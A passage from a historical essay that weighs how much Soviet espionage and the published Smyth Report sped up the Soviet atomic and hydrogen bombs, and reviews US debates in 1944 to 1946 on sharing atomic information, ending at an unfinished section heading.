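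Other agents filled in details. Russell McNutt, an engineer, helped design the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and supplied plans of them. His Soviet handlers wanted him to move there, but he refused to leave a summer resort he had invested in in upstate New York. David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, gave sketches of parts he had worked on, but couldn't provide a mathematical formula that a Soviet officer once asked him for. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, the project's security staff handled about 100 suspected espionage cases. But Fuchs, the most damaging spy, went on working at Los Alamos until June 1946.

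Soviet intelligence wanted practical knowledge more than theory. In 1943 Boris Podolsky, a distinguished theoretical physicist outside the project, brought the Soviet embassy a memorandum on gaseous diffusion and asked for a scientific post in Russia. Haynes says the officers lost interest because the Soviet Union already had plenty of good theorists and needed people who knew how to turn the theory into a working bomb.

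According to Schweber and colleagues, the most valuable finding that Fuchs and Hall sent was that the fairly simple mechanism of the Hiroshima bomb would not work with plutonium. The Americans had hoped it would, but plutonium from a reactor undergoes too much spontaneous fission, so the bomb would have fizzled. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that this was totally new to the Soviet physicists, who had no plutonium to study. They could have discovered it themselves only after making some, and their first experimental reactor did not run until December 1946. By then they had known for well over a year that a plutonium bomb would need implosion.

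### Why the MAUD report lay unused

The MAUD report reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody there acted on it for about a year. Vannevar Bush briefed Roosevelt on its contents that same October, and the president told him to explore the matter.

Holloway gives two reasons. The German army was driving towards Moscow, so the Soviet leaders had more urgent concerns than a weapon that might be ready in two or three years. Beria also suspected a trap. Cairncross and the other well-placed British spies were sending such good material that he wondered whether British intelligence had planted it. In a letter quoted in Holloway's book, a former KGB officer wrote that Beria thought the enemy wanted to lure the Soviet Union into spending enormous sums on work with no future. Carnegie Corporation's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article about the book, uses this suspicion to explain why Stalin and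 Beria still felt no urgency in the summer of 1945, although their agents had told them an American test was coming.

Beria had the report for a year without having a competent physicist judge it. Even the scientists whom the government consulted in 1942 about resuming uranium research were not allowed to know about it. Kurchatov first saw it that October or November. He wrote that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought, and that the report was clearly the work of very good physicists. A competent reader could therefore tell a good deal about whether the report was genuine from its physics alone.

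It is hard to estimate how much time early access to secrets saved the Soviet Union, because its bomb project remained small until Hiroshima. The Soviet government had the main British conclusion almost as soon as the American government did, and Fuchs and Hall kept it informed of much that followed. After Hiroshima, Stalin told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked. The bombing also removed any suspicion that remained, despite the secret papers, that the whole subject was a hoax.

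### How Kurchatov used and checked the intelligence

Only Beria and Kurchatov had access to all the stolen material. Kurchatov wrote that it allowed Soviet scientists "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". But he couldn't tell most of them where his ideas came from. He suggested promising lines of research at meetings and seminars, and his colleagues then investigated them independently. He acquired a great reputation for scientific intuition. Some colleagues assumed that another secret Soviet group was working on the same problems, and learned the truth only when the archives began to open around the time the Soviet Union collapsed.

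This arrangement protected the spies but wasted some of the intelligence they sent. Physicists whom Kurchatov steered toward the right approach still had to do the work without the American figures that might have shortened it. Thousands of engineers building the plants received no stolen papers.

Khariton, who ran the weapons laboratory, did see the bomb's design. He told the journalist Andrew Higgins, in *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, that it was helpful but difficult to use. He had sketches without all the calculations behind them, so his team repeated the calculations to check that the sketches were not disinformation. The stolen design therefore saved them from having to find one that worked, but it saved them much less of the work of understanding it.

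Two sources were worth much more than one. Fuchs alone might have been mistaken, or American intelligence might have been feeding him false information. Hall, who had a different job, was much less likely to make the same mistakes or receive the same false story. Greenglass, who knew the hardware but not the theory, added some confirmation. Haynes calls this combination of senior scientist, junior scientist and machinist ideal. The Soviet designers also had a personal interest in being sure, as Khariton suggested when he told Higgins that one could imagine "what pleasures would have awaited us" if the first test had failed.

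Separate teams also checked the information. Schweber and Wellerstein write that German scientists formed the core of this effort. A review of Gordin's book in the Jackson Free Press says nearly the opposite, that the Soviets were too suspicious to make much use of the Germans they had captured. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) calls the German role controversial. The Germans clearly made a difference at least in uranium metal production, the work that had earned Riehl his medal.

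By 1946 the project had settled on copying the American plutonium bomb. Khariton and others had been working on their own design and were reluctant to drop it, but Stalin wanted a bomb quickly and they knew the American one worked. In November 1945 Pyotr Kapitsa, the most eminent Soviet physicist, had complained to Stalin that the project was merely repeating the American approach, which he considered long and expensive. In 1951 Khariton's laboratory tested a bomb of its own design, which he said was much smaller than the American one and twice as powerful. His team could evidently design bombs, but in 1945 they could not be sure that a design of their own would work the first time.

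Gordin concludes that the spies spared the Soviet project uncertainty but perhaps did not save it time. This seems half right. Certainty saves time when it lets a project drop the alternatives, as it did for the bomb itself, where the Soviets chose one tested design. But Holloway says the Soviet Union pursued every path to fissile material, as the United States had. Soviet planners knew from Fuchs that gaseous diffusion worked, but luckily for them, they built reactors anyway.

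### What the Smyth Report added

Kurchatov could give anyone a Russian translation of the Smyth Report, which was on sale in American shops, but showing a factory manager a stolen plant drawing risked exposing a source. According to Gordin, the report served as a general guide to isotope separation methods, a checklist of problems to solve, and a primer for the thousands of engineers and workers whom the government drafted into the project.

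The Soviet project grew in a few years from a laboratory to an industry, and most of the people it recruited knew nothing about atomic energy. A published checklist and primer could help teach them. The spies' material was not written for beginners, and hardly anyone was allowed to read it.

Publications may also have helped to fill a gap in the stolen material. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, which is made in reactors, but Fuchs's specialist knowledge of production was in uranium enrichment. The Joint Committee reasoned that the Soviet Union would have had a broad gap in its knowledge of reactors unless it had another informant. It suggested Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist who had worked on the Canadian reactor. Pontecorvo fled to the Soviet Union in September 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, and the committee admitted that he might not have betrayed anything before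 then. May knew something about the Hanford reactors, though nobody was sure how much he had passed on. Smyth's book, which had an appendix on the Chicago reactor and chapters on plutonium production, may therefore have given Moscow information that its spies had not.

The reviewer in the Jackson Free Press goes further and says that openly published American reports helped the Soviet effort most. He accepts that Fuchs saved time, but argues that fuel is the hardest part of building a bomb and that none of the spies' information was crucial. His claim about the spies is more persuasive for Los Alamos than for Oak Ridge, since Fuchs and McNutt both sent information about producing fuel. But his argument is useful because it raises the question of which task each source helped with.

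### Estimates of the time saved

Most estimates are that espionage saved the Soviet Union between one and three years. Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. William Laurence, a science writer at the *New York Times*, reported that Fuchs's former colleagues at Los Alamos thought he had saved the Soviet Union at least a year. Laurence's own estimate was at least three years and possibly ten. He gave no argument for ten, which seems implausible given that Zeldovich and Khariton had calculated a critical mass in kilograms by 1941.

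The Joint Committee estimated in a report published in April 1951 that Fuchs, Pontecorvo, May and Greenglass had together sped up the Soviet bomb by at least 18 months. This is one of the few estimates that came with some reasoning. The committee's staff judged that the American project would have been at least 18 months further along if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviet Union learned from spies by the end of 1945. They stressed that the Americans had built three kinds of enrichment plant because they did not know which would prove best, and that Soviet planners could avoid many of those false leads.

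The committee's estimate of 18 months may not be wrong, but it has three weaknesses. It rests partly on how much time the technical knowledge would have saved the Americans, who had plenty of uranium and so would have saved more time than a country without ore. The staff were also estimating the progress of the whole programme in 1951, not the date of the first bomb. And they counted Pontecorvo but left out Hall. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, was more cautious. In June 1951 he told Parliament that the government could only imagine what atomic knowledge the Soviet Union had possessed, "because we cannot know" (Hansard, 1951).

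After the Cold War, former KGB officers and Soviet scientists disagreed publicly about how much spying had contributed to the Soviet bomb. The officers claimed that spies deserved most of the credit. Khariton and Smirnov rejected this in *The Khariton version* (1993), and *Soviet scientists speak out* (1993) describes how they pointed to the work that Soviet physicists had done before the German invasion. The Russian intelligence service eventually took a moderate position. In The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB*, the service's first deputy head, Vyacheslav Trubnikov, acknowledged the use of foreign information but said that an atomic bomb was not something "that someone could look at and copy, just like that".

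Khariton told Higgins that the stolen plans had brought the first Soviet explosion forward "by two or three years". The admission is striking because he was angry at the KGB's boasts, and he was one of the few people who had used the plans. It doesn't contradict what he wrote with Smirnov, because the physicists could have done most of the work and still have needed two or three more years to do all of it. But he was 89 and recalling decisions from almost half a century earlier, and he couldn't know how the project would have gone without Fuchs.

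According to the Carnegie Corporation, Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. On that estimate, the intelligence saved between 16 and 40 months, counting from the first Soviet test in August 1949. Holloway's main reason is that Soviet physicists were already advanced enough to understand what they received, so they could have found much of it themselves. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) cites estimates that all the spies combined saved about two years, and Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, estimate that Fuchs saved one or perhaps two.

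American forecasts from the 1940s offer a rough check on Holloway's dates. The forecasters could read the Smyth Report but did not know how much the spies had taken, so they were in effect predicting when the Soviet Union would get a bomb with published help alone. According to the CIA, American intelligence analysts in October 1946 expected one between 1950 and 1953. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a calculation by physicists that year that came to five years, or about 1951. Both forecasts are close to Holloway's dates, but others were much later. Arthur Compton said in 1948 that it would take until at least 1952 and that he wouldn't be surprised by 1970, and Groves's estimate of twenty years would have meant 1965. Forecasters could also have misjudged Soviet industry or ore, so the two forecasts that agree with Holloway give his dates only modest support.

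Hardly anyone has tried to estimate how much the Smyth Report sped up the Soviet bomb. All the estimates above compare a Soviet Union that had both the report and the spies with one that had only the report, so they can't show how long the project would have taken without either.

### Uranium, reactors and enrichment

Kurchatov at first expected to have a bomb in 1947. Beria wrote to Stalin that they could not meet that date, and then postponed it again. The test in August 1949 amazed Western governments by coming so soon, but it was about two years late by the Soviet timetable. Kurchatov had held a description of a working bomb since the summer of 1945, and the delays were mostly in getting fissile material.

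The first shortage was of uranium. During the war Kurchatov could not get nearly enough for a graphite reactor, and he had no heavy water for a heavy-water reactor. In May 1945 a Soviet mission that included Khariton went to Germany to look for what remained of the German project. It found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Kurchatov later told Khariton that this had saved a year in building the experimental reactor. American troops had meanwhile taken 1,000 tons from an area that was about to become part of the Soviet zone. Soviet prospectors learned only in 1946 how large the deposits were in the Erzgebirge, the mountains on the German border with Czechoslovakia. Most of the uranium for the early project came from Eastern Europe.

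If Kurchatov was right, a lucky find of uranium oxide saved a year on the experimental reactor, about as much time as Fuchs saved on the bomb by the lower estimates. No document could have replaced that material. But the find may not have brought the bomb forward by a year, because the much larger reactor that made the plutonium needed far more uranium, which miners still had to dig up.

The production reactor started in June 1948, according to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books. It then broke down, and Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that the project had to close it for a year. That cannot be quite right if the dates of the reactor's start and the bomb test are correct. They are only fourteen months apart, so a year's closure would have left two months to make the plutonium, extract it and shape it into a bomb. The closure was probably shorter, but it was still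 a serious delay for a project that had a bomb design but lacked the plutonium for it.

Enrichment went worse, and the Soviet Union produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway thinks that if it had come earlier, the first Soviet bomb would have used uranium and the simpler Hiroshima mechanism. Fuchs was, as the Joint Committee had said, the great betrayer of the theory behind gaseous diffusion, but the Soviet plants took so long to get working that his information about enrichment did not hasten the 1949 test. It may have brought forward the later uranium bombs. Information about the barriers and corrosion was useful only to people who could manufacture the barriers and stop the corrosion.

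The dates of the reactors suggest how much the material governed the pace. Fermi's reactor first ran in December 1942, and the Americans tested a plutonium bomb a little over 31 months later. Kurchatov's first ran in December 1946, and his test came 32 months later. He had an American bomb design and the Smyth Report, yet this stretch took him as long as it took the Americans, who had to invent everything. Recovery from a terrible war accounts for some of this, so the dates don't show that the information was useless. But they count against Haynes's claim that espionage let the Soviet project succeed in a fraction of the time and with a fraction of the manpower. The staffing figures do too, since over 600,000 people were working on the Soviet project in some way in 1951, and about 500,000 had worked on the American one.

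Western governments had bought up most of the good uranium ore they knew of, and Gordin notes that the poorer Soviet ore was adequate for reactors but made enrichment slower and more expensive. That pushed the Soviet Union towards plutonium, which required the more difficult bomb design. By giving away that design, Fuchs and Hall made Groves's attempt to control uranium less effective.

### A calculation with two tasks

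A simple calculation shows why the order in which help arrives matters. Suppose a project has to produce fissile material and design a bomb, works on both at once, and has a bomb when the slower task is finished. If the material takes *M* months and the design takes *D* months, the project takes max(*M*, *D*) months, the larger of the two.

Suppose that, counting from July 1945, the Soviet project would have needed 78 months to produce the material and 72 months to design the bomb without any help. The Smyth Report would save 12 months on the material but none on the design, because censors removed nearly everything about the bomb itself. Spying would save 27 months on the material and 30 on the design. Because much of the information about material from the two sources overlapped, together they would save 29 months there rather than the full 39.

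| Help available | Material ready | Design ready | Bomb ready | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 78 months | 72 months | 78 months | January 1952 |
| Print only | 66 months | 72 months | 72 months | July 1951 |
| Spying only | 51 months | 42 months | 51 months | October 1949 |
| Both | 49 months | 42 months | 49 months | August 1949 |

Only the 49 months in the last row is a historical fact. All the other numbers are invented, though a few are not arbitrary. The print-only date falls within Holloway's range for a Soviet Union without spies. The 72 months for an unaided design ends in 1951, the year in which Khariton's team really did test its own design. (They had by then learned a lot from copying the American bomb, but had also spent several years copying it.)

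On these figures, the Smyth Report saves 6 months if there are no spies. It makes the material available a year earlier, but the design isn't ready until six months after that. If spies have already passed on their information, the report saves only 2 months. Spying saves 27 months without the report and 23 with it. The time each source saved has no single correct value, because it depends on whether the other source is assumed to be available. The separate savings of 6 and 27 months add up to 33, but the two sources together save only 29.

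Because Truman and Stimson did not know about Fuchs or Hall when they released the report, they would have been right, on these figures, to expect it to shorten the American monopoly by six months. It would actually have shortened it by two, because spies had already done most of the damage.

Different assumptions can easily change the result. Suppose the Smyth Report, by training engineers and explaining reactors, cut 19 months from the time needed to produce the material, while spying cut only 10, with no overlap between the two. The bomb is still ready in 49 months with both sources and in 78 with neither, and the report alone still saves six months. But spying alone now saves only 10 months, and adding the report saves another 19. The two sources complement each other because spying solves the design problem, and the report speeds up material production, which then becomes the bottleneck.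 The reviewer in the Jackson Free Press would have to believe roughly this.

The choice between these two sets of numbers depends on how much of the help with plutonium production came from spies. The narrow circulation of the spies' material and the gap on reactors favour the second set. But the first seems somewhat more likely, because the spies sent so much engineering data and censors had taken the measurements engineers needed out of Smyth's book. The evidence about who in the plutonium plants saw which papers is thin, though, and the figure of two months saved by publications should not be treated as an estimate.

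### The hydrogen bomb and what tests gave away

A state can also give away information by testing a weapon. In September 1949 an American aircraft flying between Japan and Alaska picked up radioactive particles from the first Soviet bomb. Vannevar Bush, who headed the panel that reviewed the evidence, later testified that the particles had revealed a considerable amount about the bomb's type and how the Soviets had made it. People argued for a long time about whether the Soviet Union learned as much from American tests of the hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from joining light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones.

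Fuchs attended a conference at Los Alamos in April 1946 on the "Super", Edward Teller's early design for a hydrogen bomb, and passed its contents to Moscow in 1948. Truman decided in January 1950 to press ahead with a hydrogen bomb. When Fuchs's confession became public soon afterwards, Teller and other supporters of the project argued that his information might have given the Soviet Union a head start.

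In May 1952 Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wrote to Gordon Dean that Soviet scientists would have failed to build a hydrogen bomb if they had followed Fuchs's information, as the Americans had failed with the same ideas. American calculations in 1950 had shown that every important point of the 1946 programme was wrong. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam came up with the design that would work in 1951, and Bethe thought they had reached it through a series of accidents. Teller replied that the discovery was not so accidental. He argued that scientists who modified the early ideas might well arrive at the later one, and that Fuchs might have disclosed a principle that was central to the new design and that the Los Alamos scientists had discussed in 1946.

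Hirsch and Mathews agreed with Bethe about Fuchs and suspected that the Soviets had learned the secret from American tests instead. The United States exploded its first full hydrogen device, called Mike, in the Pacific in November 1952. According to Bethe, a competent group could have worked out the essential principle from the isotopes in the fallout. The Soviet Union tested a comparable bomb three years later, and Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that he would have expected it to take about that long. Bush had tried to get the Mike test postponed, partly because he was sure it would help the Soviets, but others insisted on testing early to stay ahead. If Hirsch and Mathews were right, that decision gave the Soviets the secret.

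Soviet archives have since supported Bethe on the first point and undermined him on the second. *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (Holloway, 1996) describes the findings of German Goncharov, a Russian weapons scientist who had access to the presidential archive. Fuchs's reports started Soviet interest in the hydrogen bomb but did not lead to a workable design. Soviet scientists spent years on a version of Teller's failed idea and gave it up only in early 1954. Fuchs had passed on the principle that worried Teller, although he told the FBI he hadn't. Nobody in Moscow recognized its importance in the late 1940s, and Teller didn't either until 1951. Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from the Mike test. A memorandum to Georgy Malenkov, who succeeded Stalin as prime minister in 1953, shows that they weren't even certain it had been a hydrogen explosion.

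The spies may have delayed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. The government gave Fuchs's material to a group under Zeldovich and withheld it from another that included Andrei Sakharov. Zeldovich's group worked on Teller's mistaken design. Sakharov, without seeing the intelligence, devised the bomb that the Soviet Union tested in August 1953, which gave a large explosion but could not be scaled up indefinitely. Khariton complained to Higgins that the spies had passed on the American ideas without realizing "it was all wrong". Sakharov's exceptional ability may also explain some of the difference between the groups. But Fuchs had earned credibility with the atomic bomb, which probably made his information about the hydrogen bomb harder to dismiss.

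American tests did help in a less specific way. Like the bombing of Hiroshima, they showed the Soviets that a weapon was possible, but the Soviets still had to work out how to build it. By the spring of 1954 Soviet aircraft were collecting debris from American explosions, and scientists could tell that the huge test of that March had been a hydrogen bomb. Holloway says they did not work out its design from the debris. In November 1955, before testing their own new design, Kurchatov, Khariton and others wrote to the Soviet leaders that, judging by the size of American explosions, the Americans had probably found the same principle.

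The British may have learned the design itself from fallout. Bethe recalled that British scientists told him in 1960 they had found the principle by analysing debris from the 1955 Soviet test, samples of which the United States had given them to get their opinion. This account rests only on Bethe's memory of a conversation, but he had chaired the American committee that analysed Soviet fallout and knew what such debris could reveal.

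Public announcements could also speed up a rival's program without revealing anything technical. In the summer of 1949, Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with a hydrogen bomb, but Beria did nothing. When Truman announced at the end of January 1950 that the United States would pursue one, Beria immediately asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them within a month.

### The Korean War

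Whether a year or two mattered depends on what happened in that time. Haynes argues that the early Soviet bomb helped bring about the Korean War. For several years, Stalin had refused North Korea's requests for permission to invade the South. He agreed in 1950 and, according to Haynes, gave three reasons in his message to the North Koreans. The communists had won in China, the American secretary of state had left South Korea out of a speech listing the areas under direct American protection, and the Soviet Union now had an atomic bomb, which made Truman less likely to use his.

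The dates fit the argument well. The invasion came in June 1950, ten months after the first Soviet test, so without the spies the test would have come after the invasion, even on the lowest estimate of the time they saved. But two of Stalin's three reasons would have remained without the bomb, and he may have mentioned it partly to encourage an ally. Khariton suggested that a shortage of plutonium left the Soviet Union with no bombs between its first test and the second in 1951. If so, Stalin was relying on the Americans to believe he had some. Haynes calls the bomb a contributing factor, which is about as much as the message can support.

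He also argues that it was especially dangerous for Stalin, rather than one of his successors, to have the bomb. Keeping it from Stalin would have required a much longer delay. Stalin died in March 1953, 42 months after the first test, and even the latest date in Holloway's range is before then.

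## Should the United States have shared atomic information with the Soviet Union by agreement?

Even without spies, the Soviet Union would probably have had a bomb by the early 1950s. Some of the people who built the American bomb had expected their monopoly to be short, and they wanted to use the time to reach an agreement with Stalin. They had three proposals, which their opponents often treated as one. The United States could tell Stalin that it was building a bomb, exchange scientific information with other countries including the Soviet Union, or join the Soviet Union in placing the whole technology under international control. None of these meant handing over the design of a bomb at the outset, and the first required no technical disclosure at all.

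### Telling Stalin before Hiroshima

Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned in England how far the Allied atomic project had got. He then wrote memoranda for the American and British governments, which he later quoted in *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950), an open letter to the United Nations. In July 1944 he warned that without an agreement on control, "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace". He wanted the wartime allies to consult each other early, because they would all face the same danger and he hoped that dealing with it together would help them trust each other on other matters.

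By March 1945 Bohr had gone beyond asking for a conversation. He wrote that nobody could be safe from secret preparations unless every country had full access to scientific discoveries and opened its major industrial and military enterprises to international control. He thought the countries that had pioneered the technology were best placed to propose this, because they had valuable information to offer in return.

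Roosevelt and Churchill turned Bohr down in September 1944. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), a short note that uses the British code name for atomic energy, they rejected the suggestion that "the world should be informed" with a view to an agreement on control. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. The suggestion they rejected was broader than Bohr's proposal, which was for consultations among allies.

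Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Leo Szilard, argued in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would ruin the chance of an agreement, because other countries would not trust a nation that had secretly prepared such a weapon and suddenly used it. They preferred to demonstrate the bomb to United Nations representatives in a desert or on a barren island. But they advised the government to consider delaying even a demonstration if an agreement seemed unlikely. They reasoned that rivals would join the race reluctantly if they had to guess whether a bomb would work, and that the United States could use the delay to extend its lead.

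The Franck Report predicted in June 1945 that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. The report also called it foolish to rely on a shortage of Soviet uranium, given the size of the country and of the territory it was acquiring in Europe. Most of the early Soviet uranium came from that territory. But the report was written without knowledge that Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall were passing information from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. Stalin already had much better evidence about the bomb than guesswork, so American secrecy could no longer do much to keep him out of the arms race.

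The Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up to advise on atomic policy, changed its mind about telling Stalin of the bomb. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, suggested at its meeting on 31 May that two Soviet scientists might watch the first test. James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, opposed telling the Soviets anything. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, reports that on 6 June Stimson told Truman the committee recommended secrecy until the bomb had been used on Japan. Ten days later the committee's four scientific advisers asked it to reconsider. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China beforehand that the weapon might soon be ready, and inviting their suggestions for cooperation.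 These advisers saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb on Japan, so support for telling Stalin was not limited to people who shared the Chicago group's objections to the bombing. The committee finally agreed with its advisers that he should be told.

*Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (Bundy and Makins, 1945) records Stimson's plan for what Truman might say at the Potsdam conference in July. If the talks were going well, Truman would say that the United States was developing an atomic weapon, would soon try to use it, and would want to discuss afterwards how to manage the discovery in the interests of peace. If Stalin asked for details, Truman would decline to say more for the time being.

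Truman said much less. He mentioned a weapon of unusual destructive force but did not say it was atomic or propose any later discussion. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that witnesses disagreed about Stalin's reply. Truman remembered Stalin saying he hoped Truman would use the weapon against Japan, Anthony Eden heard Stalin only thank him, and Stalin's interpreter saw Stalin nod.

### Stimson's memorandum and the cabinet

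At Potsdam, Stimson opposed sharing atomic technology soon. He argued in *Reflections on the Basic Problems Which Confront Us* that no world organization could control atomic energy effectively if one of its leading members was a secret-police state. He wanted to go slowly until the Soviet Union put into practice the freedoms promised in its constitution, and to look for ways to use the American lead to encourage this. By September he had decided that demanding these freedoms would cause too much resentment to succeed.

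Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, argued for an early approach to the Soviet Union. He expected it to have the bomb within four to twenty years, and thought the exact date mattered far less than whether it was by then a willing partner. He warned that if the United States went on negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", Soviet leaders would grow more suspicious and work harder to get their own. He admitted that an approach might help them get it a little sooner, but thought a permanent agreement was worth that risk.

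His proposal was mostly about weapons. The United States would offer to stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed not to make or improve them either. It would offer to impound the bombs it had if all three countries promised not to use one without the others' consent. The three might also exchange the benefits of future work on commercial and humanitarian uses. He wanted to make the offer directly to Moscow because he thought the Soviets would not take a conference of small nations seriously.

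Stimson's memorandum is persuasive about the harm of waiting but weak on why Stalin would accept an agreement. Stimson relied on the maxim that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him". In July he had written that an autocracy's policy is tied to one man's life and may change completely under his successor. He did not address that problem in September, although he now wanted an agreement that would last forever.

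Truman's cabinet discussed the matter on 21 September. According to the notes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), Stimson said that "the secret will give itself away", and six of those present agreed with him outright, including Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State. Fred Vinson, the Treasury Secretary, objected that the United States might give everything and receive nothing. He said that if it gave away the bomb, then to be consistent it should give away all its other weapons too. Tom Clark, the Attorney General, wanted to go on carrying a big stick. Truman had to point out that they were considering exchanging scientific knowledge, not industrial knowledge.

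This distinction was lost in press coverage the day after the meeting. An American newspaper correspondent reported that the Commerce Secretary, Henry Wallace, had proposed to "reveal the secret of the atomic bomb to Russia", in a story carried as N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Bomb Secret*. Wallace had supported Stimson's general approach, but the proposal was Stimson's and did not include the secret. Patterson explicitly noted in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* that Stimson had not recommended revealing how to produce the weapon.

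John Snyder, another of Truman's advisers, had a more useful response to Vinson's complaint. He wanted further study, but thought the government might use the issue to find out how far it could depend on other nations to cooperate. An exchange of basic science would suit that purpose well, because each side would give up little and could stop if the other sent nothing back.

Navy Secretary James Forrestal afterwards urged the president in writing to bide his time or, failing that, to take the question to the UN Security Council, according to a summary in the Truman papers, *Pages 67-68 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023). In October he asked more bluntly whether they were going to turn the bomb over to "a piece of paper", according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945). The Chicago scientists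 had raised the same worry, writing that no nation could stake its existence on other nations' signatures, so any agreement needed effective controls.

Byrnes had the strongest objection, which was that such controls might not be possible. According to the State Department's minutes for 23 October, he had discussed this with Oppenheimer, who thought Washington should have contacted Stalin a month earlier. Byrnes told him that American representatives could hardly get around in Romania and Bulgaria to find out what was happening there, and that conditions in the Soviet Union were considerably worse. He asked whether full inspection was possible in such a country, and said Oppenheimer finally admitted that the situation was pretty bad.

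On 15 November Truman, Clement Attlee and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, announced a compromise. They would exchange basic scientific literature with any nation that did the same, but would not release details of industrial applications until there were enforceable safeguards. They also proposed a United Nations commission to work out those safeguards. Byrnes took the idea to Moscow in December, and the Soviet government accepted it. Some senators still thought he was going there to give away the bomb. According to notes in the Truman Library, Acheson told the cabinet that the senators had misunderstood, and Senator Kenneth McKellar replied that he opposed giving the Russians anything the United States had developed on the atomic bomb.

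### How the Acheson-Lilienthal plan staged disclosure

The United States had promised to negotiate on international control but had not decided what it wanted. In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under Acheson, and the committee appointed a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority in Tennessee. Oppenheimer was the board's only nuclear physicist and its most influential member. In about seven weeks the board completed *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan.

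The board first tried to design an inspection system, then unanimously decided not to rely on one. A country developing atomic power would need many of the same mines, plants and skills as one building bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what it intended to do with them. A single gaseous diffusion plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Few able scientists would want such a dreary job. Inspectors would also have to know as much as the people they were inspecting, since "one cannot look intelligently for a factory" that works on an unfamiliar principle. Above all, countries running their own plants would be rivals, and each would suspect the others of cheating and be tempted to cheat first.

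The board therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would control uranium and thorium supplies, own the plants that made fissile material, and carry out any research on atomic explosives. Nations and private laboratories could still do work that was not dangerous, such as using radioactive tracers or running small research reactors. Inspectors would no longer have to guess why a government was running an enrichment plant, because no government would have the right to run one. The Authority would also spread its plants among different countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have clear warning and could use the plants on theirs.

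To set this up, the United States would have to reveal its secrets, but it could do so gradually, as the Authority became able to use them.

| When | What the United States would reveal | What it would still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| While the United Nations and national legislatures discuss the plan | Mostly qualitative theory and description, enough to judge whether control would work | Nearly all practical know-how |
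| When governments establish the Authority | Most of the remaining scientific knowledge | Production know-how and the construction of the bomb |
| When the Authority is ready to take over production | The technology it needs to run the plants | The construction of the bomb |
| When the Authority takes over research on explosives | The construction of the bomb | Nothing |

The disclosures during the negotiations were the riskiest, since the United States would have to make them before any controls existed. Acheson's committee, whose members included General Groves, estimated that these disclosures might save a country acting in bad faith as much as a year if it already had the industry, scientists and raw materials to build a bomb within five years. A slower programme would gain no appreciable time. Barnard and colleagues explained that theory saves time by ruling out unworkable alternatives,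 settling some design features and letting a project do work in parallel that it would otherwise do in sequence. They thought no reliable estimate of the time saved was possible without knowing the rival's plans and existing knowledge.

The Soviet Union already knew a good deal from its spies, so the disclosures would probably have saved it less than a year, though Kurchatov, who led its bomb project, could have circulated them more freely than stolen papers. Little of the material would have stayed secret anyway. A committee of leading Manhattan Project scientists had already sorted American atomic secrets into those to release immediately, those to release eventually, and those to keep unless there was effective international control. The negotiators would have needed only material from the first two groups, including about a third of the items marked for eventual release.

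The plan also protected the United States if negotiations collapsed. A government can't take back information, but in the early stages the Americans would still have their bombs, plants and stockpiles, and another country could not acquire those by learning reactor theory. The board was relying on fissile material being the bottleneck. It also saw a danger in sharing too little, since other governments had to know enough to be confident that the Americans were not hiding anything relevant, and the Authority needed technical mastery to do its job.

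The order of events looked much less attractive from Moscow. The Authority's first task would be to survey and control raw materials, so foreigners would be looking for uranium in Soviet territory early on, while the United States could keep making bombs until a later date that the plan did not set. The survey would show other countries Soviet mines and industry that they knew little about, in exchange for American disclosures of physics that the Soviet Union largely had already. The American military was also reluctant to exchange that kind of information. In a paper published by the State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended against sharing information on raw materials for the time being.

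### What Baruch changed, and why the Soviet Union refused

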